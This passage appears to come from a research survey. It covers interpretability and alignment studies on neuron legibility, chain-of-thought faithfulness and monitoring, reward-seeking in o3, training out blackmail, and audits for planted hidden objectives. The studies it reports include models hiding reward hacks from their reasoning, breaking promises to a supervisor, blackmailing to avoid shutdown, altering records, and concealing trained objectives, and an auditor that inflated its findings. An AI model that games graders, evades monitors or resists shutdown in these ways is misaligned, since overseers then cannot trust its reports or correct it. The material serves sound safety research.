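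Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoder features were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In March 2025, it reported that an ordinary linear probe, a much simpler tool, was nearly perfect, even on prompts unlike those in its training data. Probes that used a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

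By December 2025, the change had become a general strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as probing a model or reading its written reasoning, and to design new ones only when these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change with a case from Anthropic, where steering a Claude model's activations had worked better than more complex methods for studying how it behaves when it recognises a test. The podcast host Wiblin reports that Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

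These results are stronger evidence against one tool than against the idea that models contain readable mechanisms, because a method can detect harmful intent without explaining how the model recognises it.

### The case for reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that much of the field had gone in the wrong direction. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects the main reason for using learned dictionaries, the theory of *superposition*. Under this theory, a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of them. If so, researchers must untangle these combinations before they can study anything else. Cammarata helped publish the early evidence for superposition and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it.

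Part of Cammarata's case comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. When researchers first examined its last layer, they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata retrained the network on the same data and at the same size, but with later improvements to its architecture, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He blames the original confusion on flaws in the architecture and on weak tools. In smaller versions of the network, neurons represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that the theory of superposition would predict.

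He also thinks that many neurons look polysemantic because they grow by association. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final version might think the examples were unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Earlier studies had found far fewer interpretable neurons, and one that he started at OpenAI in 2023 put the share at about 1.7% by its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered a single job.

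Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provided more systematic evidence in November. They studied a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. They made three main findings:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.
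- Most neurons had one computational role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- With only a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

The researchers also used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. In a further test, they disabled a neuron and substituted simulated activations, which reversed 73% of the damage they considered recoverable. This is a harder test of a description than whether it sounds right. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

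Goodfire's claims drew both praise and criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, since someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still understand very little about how the neurons work together.

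inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how the number of neurons involved changes with size. The pseudonymous study covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep active per token to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If each neuron had a ten-word description, the list for one token of the largest model would run to nearly three million words. Most of those neurons may have nothing to do with the behaviour that a researcher wants to explain, so the list could be much shorter for a particular question. But clear neurons don't automatically make for a short explanation.

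The same study found that the model Goodfire tested is less sparse, needing about 12% of its active neurons, when the analysis includes an always-active part that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent clarity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into groups. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether the same is true of Goodfire's model, or tested the 90% estimate.

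Another objection is compatible with much of what Goodfire found. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons probably do not store features in overlapping combinations, partly because this would create too much interference. But she expects features to overlap this way in the *residual stream*, the shared list of numbers through which layers pass information to each other. If she is right, researchers can read what many neurons do but may still struggle to follow the information passed between them.

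testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's work and recalls why people wanted interpretability in the first place. They hoped to explain unexpected behaviour and to anticipate it in new situations. High accuracy on ordinary text is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a neuron's description will hold in the unusual cases that matter most. The parentheses networks are a warning here, since some of their attention heads behaved differently on unfamiliar strings.

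Money is also at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This makes independent tests more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the evidence. The case for legible neurons is now strong enough that researchers should not assume they need a learned dictionary, but the case that they understand the models is much weaker.

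### Splitting weights and translating activations

Some newer methods start from the weights. *Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original, chosen so that each input needs only a few. Suppose a layer turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y). One split has a piece that outputs (x, x) and a piece that outputs (y, −y). Another has a piece for each output, (x + y, 0) and (0, x − y). Both add up to the original layer, but if most inputs contain only x or only y, the first split is better because those inputs need only one piece. Linsefors notes that one such method, VPD, found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers of a language model than there are neurons, which she takes as evidence against superposition there. Requiring the pieces to match the real weights limits the choice more than a dictionary of activations does, but the preference for few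 pieces still comes from the researcher.

Researchers can also train a model that is simpler from the start. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar prediction error. The researchers did not know how to make such models much larger while keeping them readable. The circuits also explain a newly trained model rather than one that people already use.

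*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. One copy of the language model describes an activation pattern in writing, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions became more informative during training, and they helped Anthropic find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one. But training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and a misleading one could in principle still help the second copy reconstruct the pattern. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

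### From full explanations to narrower tests

In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a change at Anthropic similar to the one at DeepMind. The interpretability team had long aimed mainly to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. This work can succeed without a complete account of the model if it finds the cause of a particular action.

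*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to test whether a model's internal workings can be used to tell how robustly it solves a mathematical problem. The organisers take an olympiad problem that a model has answered correctly and produce variants, for example with different numbers. Competitors must predict from the original problem and the model's internals whether the model will also answer the variants correctly.

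In early trials with an eight-billion-weight model, a probe on the model's activations was right about 58% of the time, give or take about 7.5 percentage points. Guessing would give 50%, so the probe may be little better than chance. A method based on the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning was right 69% of the time, give or take about 10 points. Both were simple baselines for competitors to beat, and neither tried to trace how the model solved the problem.

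## Asking a language model which rule it follows

Unlike the orbit network, a language model can answer when researchers ask which rule it follows, and a true answer would save them the work of tracing circuits. Claude misdescribed how it added 36 and 59, but that was a single sum. Better evidence on whether such answers are true comes from experiments in which researchers trained a rule into a model, so they knew the correct answer.

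### Stating a function from scattered examples

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on 19 simple functions of whole numbers, such as x + 14 and x modulo 2. Each function's name was six random letters. A typical training example gave one input between −99 and 98 and the matching output. No example contained a definition of a function. The model saw each input of each function about 13 times.

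The researchers then asked the model what each named function computes. The prompt contained no examples, and the model could not write out any reasoning first. It gave a correct definition, as a line of Python code, for most of the simple functions, but did poorly on more complicated ones that both multiply x and add a constant. It could also work back from an output to an input, although it had been trained only in the other direction.

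A model might answer "x + 14" out of habit, whatever its training. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often it gave the same definition when they asked about the other names. A model that always picks one of the 19 definitions scores 1/19 on this baseline, or about 5%, and the real scores were well above it. In four other tasks, models also had to state something that no single training example revealed:

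| Training examples | What the model had to state | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from an unnamed city to known cities | The city | Correct 56% of the time |
| Single flips of a coin | Whether heads comes up 70% or 80% of the time | The probabilities it gave pointed to the right coin for 22 of 24 fine-tuned models |
| Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the correct value, on average |
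| Outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |

When asked the question, the models could have recalled some training examples and worked out the answer from them. Treutlein and colleagues think this unlikely, because GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than after training on them. It therefore probably combined the evidence during training. The researchers saw this ability partly as a risk, since a model might piece together dangerous facts that its developers had removed from the training text.

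In all five tasks, a "correct" reply is one that matched the rule the researchers used to produce the data, which may differ from the rule the network follows. In the city task, every known city in the training data was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed one. The models' predicted distances were off by an average of 283 kilometres for other distant cities, and were less accurate for cities closer than 2,000 kilometres. If the unnamed city was Paris, a network that measured distances from it would be as accurate for Brussels as for Sydney. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any they had seen. A model could therefore correctly name Paris as the city used to produce the data, even though its own predictions did not consistently match distances from Paris.

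In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) asked models about tendencies instead of functions. They fine-tuned models on choices between gambles in which the preferred option was always the riskier one. The examples never named this tendency, but the models later described themselves as risk-seeking. Models that had learned to write insecure code likewise described their code as insecure. Models that behaved differently only when the prompt contained a trigger could sometimes recognise this dependence, but they could not normally state what the trigger was.

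The failure with triggers matters because the trigger is part of the rule. Training on risky choices may have strengthened a general notion of a reckless character, which then shaped both the choices and the self-description. If so, the description would be accurate even though the model had no access to the rule behind its choices, and it would omit details that aren't part of the character, such as the trigger.

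### Hints that change the answer

Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of working, before they answer. If this passage faithfully described how the model reached its answer, people could read it instead of asking a separate question. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by adding hints to prompts. Suppose a model reliably answers B to a question, but answers C when the prompt mentions that a professor favours C. Nothing else in the prompt is different, so the hint must have changed the answer. A faithful chain of thought should therefore mention the hint, but the models usually left it out.

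Another test is to ask a model opposite questions. If it answers "yes" to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Elbe?" and "Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine?", it cannot have reached both answers by comparing the lengths, even if each argument looks sensible. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists such inconsistencies among the usual signs of unfaithful reasoning, and found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

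Researchers can also edit the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which researchers cut Claude models' chains of thought short, added mistakes to them or reworded them. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is added to step three, the answer probably did not depend on step three. These studies don't give one figure for how faithful language models are, because the result varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but it used only hints about the user's opinion, on questions from a single exam. The result also depends on which text researchers examine, since *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a gap between the reasoning and the final answers of openly available models.

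A chain of thought can be useful even if it sometimes omits a hint the model used. Dhoot, in *where does hint following and concealment arise*, reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out their working when a hint required calculation. A model can follow "The answer is C" without any working, but if it works out "The answer is option number 3 × 7 − 18" in writing, it reveals that it used the hint. On this evidence, a chain of thought is most informative when the model cannot do the task without it.

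*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors detected misbehaviour better when they read a model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions, and that longer chains were usually more informative. This is compatible with the hint experiments, since a monitor can catch many bad actions even when the written reasoning is incomplete.

One way around the problem is to have the model write formal steps that a separate program runs, as some systems do with the rules they state for grid puzzles. The written steps then produce the answer. *Lie to Me* notes that this works only for structured tasks, because nobody can translate open-ended reasoning into symbols this way.

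### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Language models have less and less need to write down their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without a chain of thought, and the second is *controllability*, a model's ability to change what its chain of thought looks like when asked.

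Models with lower *perplexity* after the first stage of training were better at unwritten reasoning. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text, and a perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely options. Lowering it is the main aim of the first stage, so the usual way of improving a model also makes its written reasoning less necessary. Some changes in architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could increase controllability, and so could training on text written by other models.

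OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies. Neither shows that a model hides anything, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them. But together they led the researchers to expect that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models improve. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presented further evidence of the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and called on all leading developers to publish it for their models. If the trend continues, Dhoot's encouraging result will cover fewer tasks, because a calculation that now requires written steps may not require them in a later model.

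Controllability can also go unnoticed. Cheng points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scores higher on a controllability benchmark than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

### The accidental penalty at Google

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) explains that a training penalty for *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended, had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

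During that run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but hacking did not decline, and signs of it in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, but a rough calculation can reconcile them. If there are 100 hacks at the start, the model mentions about 89 in its reasoning and leaves 11 unmentioned. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking means 126 hacks at the end, it mentions about 80 and leaves 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks have quadrupled, while mentioned ones have fallen by only a tenth, so the 61% drop in vocabulary must come partly from the model using fewer or milder words for hacks it still mentions. Tracking the vocabulary alone would have suggested a great improvement even though the model was hacking more.

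In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is the best evidence that the penalty caused the change, though two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a big model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Training can also make a chain of thought more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for its *mutual information* with the output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. They first tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made less informative, in one case by rewarding the model for evading a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. The added training also made unsafe responses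 easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

Being informative is a weaker requirement than being faithful. A chain of thought containing only the final answer would remove all uncertainty about that answer and explain nothing. Bakker and Anwar found that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, so their models probably did more than repeat it. But a false account of what led to the output would earn the same reward as a true one if it predicted the output equally well.

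### Translating activations into sentences

Another approach is to translate the model's activations into words instead of relying on its own account, as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues took a more direct route in *Activation Oracles* (2025), training a language model to receive activations as part of its input and answer ordinary questions about them.

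The researchers checked the answers using models with a known secret. Some of these models had learned to give hints about a particular word without ever writing it. The translator had no access to that training, so it had to find the word in the activations, and a correct answer was easy to recognise. On tests of this kind, the translator did as well as or better than earlier tools for reading activations.

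A translator, like a powerful probe, can also work out a correct answer that the original model never computed. Suppose the activations contain the words "Eiffel Tower", and someone asks the translator which country they represent. The translator can answer "France" from its own knowledge, even if the model represented only the building's name. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that earlier translators could pass common benchmarks without access to any activations, and that their descriptions often reflected the translator's own knowledge. Secret words are a better test because general knowledge does not reveal them, but finding a stored word is still much easier than stating a rule that covers every input.

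In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether a model can report on its own activations without a translator. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to Claude's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked Claude whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when Lindsey had added nothing.

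In the successful trials, Claude reported the injection before writing anything about the concept. It could not have inferred the answer from its own text, so the added pattern must have caused the report. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description, but the success rate is low, the injected state is artificial, and the experiment tested whether Claude could report a concept, not a rule it follows.

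### Telling a report from a guess

A model may state its rule correctly for several reasons. The rule may have caused the statement, meaning a model following a different rule would have made a different statement. The model may have guessed, using information that an outsider could use equally well. Or training may have rewarded that wording, whatever rule the model follows. Claude's account of carrying the 1 could come from guessing or from training.

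Comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it is one way to detect guessing. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own hypothetical answers, such as whether a reply would favour one of two options. They also trained other models on the same records of behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the others did. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too.

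Guessing does not easily explain these results, and *Looking Inward* takes them as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. But the models may have access only to their behaviour. A model could predict its reply by partly computing it, much as a person can say what they would order in a restaurant without knowing why. Such a model could correctly predict that it would answer 36 + 59 with 95 and still describe its method incorrectly.

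A stricter experiment would use the design of the parentheses study. Researchers would train many copies of a language model on examples that fit two rules, with no descriptions of either, until different copies followed different rules. They would ask each copy which rule it follows, then compare its reply with its answers on inputs where the rules disagree. A guess based on the training data should be the same in every copy, because the data are the same. Treutlein and colleagues could not make this comparison with their functions, because the examples covered nearly every input in the range and left few inputs on which a rival rule could give a different answer.

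To detect trained wording, the researchers would take copies that follow the same rule and reward them for different descriptions of it, leaving their answers on the task alone. The possible origins then predict different results:

| Origin of the statement | Copies with the same data but different rules | Copies with the same rule but different rewards for wording |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Statements differ | Statements agree |
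| A guess from the data | Statements agree | Statements agree |
| Trained wording | Statements agree | Statements differ |

A real statement may have more than one of these origins. At the end of the Google run, most hacks still appeared in the model's reasoning, so its behaviour still affected what it wrote even as the penalty changed the wording. The experiment also needs candidate rules and inputs on which they give different outputs. For a model already in use, researchers may have neither, and a self-report is then most useful as a suggestion of what to test. If a model describes itself as risk-seeking, researchers can offer it new gambles and count how often it chooses the riskier option.

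## Whether a model learned the task or learned to please its grader

The rule learned by a system that acts is often easiest to state as a goal. Two goals can lead to the same actions throughout training but different actions afterwards, just as the counting and nesting rules agreed on every training string. Here, saying that a system has a goal means only that the goal predicts its actions, including in new situations.

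Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. Reaching the coin and going right therefore earned the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Varying the coin's position during training fixes the problem in CoinRun, because going right no longer reliably earns the reward.

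That remedy is harder to apply when the unintended goal is to please the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in reinforcement learning. For example, a grader for programming tasks might run tests on the code a language model writes. The model could learn to write the code its developers want, or to write whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. The developers can't add training examples that reward only the intended goal, because the grader determines the reward. When the grader makes a mistake, training favours pleasing the grader over writing the code the developers want.

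### Changing what the model believes

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to distinguish a model that aims to do the task from one that aims to please its grader. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. A model "believes" a claim here if it answers and acts as though the claim were true.

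Some models show reward-seeking in their written reasoning. In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, next to a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But written reasoning is an unreliable measure. The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests of this kind and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least 7% of the transcripts must contain such an action but no mention of a grader.

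Another approach, stating the grader's preferences in the prompt and seeing whether the model follows them, fails because capable models suspect a test. One model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice, though its answer alone looked like loyalty to users.

The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They generated articles, style guides, memos and other documents that treat a claim as true, then trained the model to predict them. Each set of beliefs took about 4,600 documents, or roughly ten million tokens. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, because a model that read about such behaviour might imitate it.

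Changing a single belief about what the grader prefers is not enough to tell whether a model learned the task or learned to please its grader. In Python, single and double quotation marks around text work the same way. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers double quotes and starts to use them. It may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like double quotes too. Højmark and colleagues had this problem with a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After the model learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

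They therefore set the grader against another party, and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on opposite versions of the conflict. The possible goals then predict different results:

| What the copy believes | Pleases the grader | Follows its developers | Ignores both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the grader wants double quotes, the developers want single | double | single | usual style |
| B: the grader wants single quotes, the developers want double | single | double | usual style |

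The measure is

grader gap = rate of double quotes in copy A − rate of double quotes in copy B.

This measure is 100 percentage points for a model that always pleases the grader, −100 for one that always follows its developers, and 0 for one that ignores both. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 96% counts about as much as one from 50% to 73%, so a style that a model already uses nearly all the time can still show an effect.

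Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. For example, when they swapped the preferences of the grader and users, the rate at which the version trained to please the grader used one coding style changed by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, since the lean shrank when they trained on more varied data.

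### Stages of one training run

The researchers then tested four versions of o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law against one another in pairs. With three features of coding style, six pairs and two directions for each conflict, they needed 36 fine-tuned copies per stage.

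The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding tests grew between the earliest and latest stages, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its task without that tool. The figures show how often each copy broke its promise:

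| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it learned anything from the documents, so the belief that the grader wants finished tasks did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. The other copy did change, and mostly kept its promise once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. All the documents made honesty more prominent, which may be why both early copies broke fewer promises than before. That can't explain the large difference between the two late copies, since both had read about honesty. A second test, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

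As with the orbit network, the researchers drew conclusions about an original model from fine-tuned copies, and fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. This is less of a concern here because the main result is a trend. If the documents made the grader sound more persuasive than its rivals, they should have done so at every stage. Later versions might learn better from documents, but then the gaps between the other parties should have grown too. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the trend.

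They also cite Anthropic's researchers, who found a representation of the grader in the activations of Claude Fable 5. Steering the activations against this representation during training changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

It is much less certain that reinforcement learning usually has this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, in which the effect did not appear. The trend may be peculiar to o3's training, or training on the documents may not have worked on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because they had to adjust their documents and training many times before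 the method worked reliably.

### What varied training favours

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a framework for studying such trends. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

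Training in many environments can favor reward-seeking over habits that work in only one. Suppose that each training step doubles the weight of every strategy that would have earned the reward. Reward-seeking starts with a weight of 1, and each environment has its own useful habit, such as "go right", with a starting weight of 100. After ten steps in a single environment, reward-seeking has a weight of 1,024 and the habit has 102,400. After one step in each of ten environments, reward-seeking again has 1,024, but each habit has only 200 because it earned the reward in only one environment.

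*Physics of RL* describes an earlier mathematical model with the same tendency. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it is very rare at the start, provided the environments are varied enough. Real training is more complicated, and the link between variety and reward-seeking is presented as a hypothesis.

Varied training environments therefore work against narrow habits like the CoinRun agent's, but they do not favor one of the remaining general strategies over another. Doing what the developers intend also works in every environment where the grader rewards it. If that goal had started with a weight of 1 in the calculation, it would also have ended with 1,024. The outcome would depend on which goal was more common at the start and how often the grader rewarded something the developers did not want.

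Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously, and that their risks differ. For example, a model might pursue reward for its own sake, or only to avoid modification so that it can pursue some other aim later. A model with either motive would side with the grader in the experiments on o3. The two motives would lead to different behaviour only when the grader had no more influence over the model, and that situation is hard to stage convincingly.

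### Good scores on the wrong lesson

Developers can also train a model directly on examples of good behaviour, but the model may learn to behave well only in similar cases. Anthropic faced this problem after a 2025 study in which models from several companies, when given fictional dilemmas, sometimes took extreme actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

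| Further training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model resists temptation | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the model explaining its values | about 3% |
| The same method with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The last two methods had nearly the same score, but the advice used about a twenty-eighth as much text and resembled the test much less. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test had lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on the audit. Such training can leave developers worse off, because they can no longer use the test to detect a problem that is still there.

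Anthropic's released models showed the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios like the test.

These results fit the idea that training on the scenarios taught the model something like "resist temptation in stories of this kind", while the advice taught it principles that also apply elsewhere. The subject of the advice was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no further training.

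In a sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude, a difference the usual test would have missed. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was falling back on expectations about AI characters from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction. Some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on playing a character called Claude.

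So they tried changing those expectations. In another experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories resembled the test, so the improvement can't come from copying its scenarios. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

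Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods work, and they acknowledge that their audit covers a limited set of failures. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments reward cheating. Despite the progress on blackmail, a later Anthropic investigation found other failures in simulated workplaces, where agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

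### Searching for a planted objective

All of these tests check for something researchers already suspect, such as a preference for the grader or a willingness to blackmail. An audit has to find an objective that nobody has identified in advance. To test whether auditors can do this, researchers train an objective into a model and ask other people to discover it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective close to reward-seeking, which was to do whatever it believed the reward models in its training would rate highly, even if users would dislike it. Reward models are learned graders, and the researchers wrote documents describing 52 fictional errors in their ratings, such as rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. They trained the model to exploit all but five of these errors and to conceal what it was doing.

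The model also exploited the five errors that it had only read about, and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. Learning 47 separate habits would not have led it to do this, so the result is evidence that it had learned to please reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features. The model also revealed what it had learned about the errors when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, although it concealed the objective when it answered as an assistant.

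The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The training data also contained documents that described the fictional errors outright, and a company that accidentally trains a model to please its grader will have no such documents to search. Methods from the exercise still informed later audits of Anthropic's products, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who released a public copy of the model for other researchers.

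Auditors are now often language models, because developers want to examine each new model in many situations. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor. The models it audited had hidden behaviours written into their *system prompts*, instructions that the auditor could not see.

At first the auditor learned to please its grader. One version was rewarded for findings that looked concerning, and another for catching the hidden behaviour. Between them, the two versions learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, a method that was harder to exploit. They also made half of the training targets harmless, so that always raising the alarm would no longer be a successful strategy.

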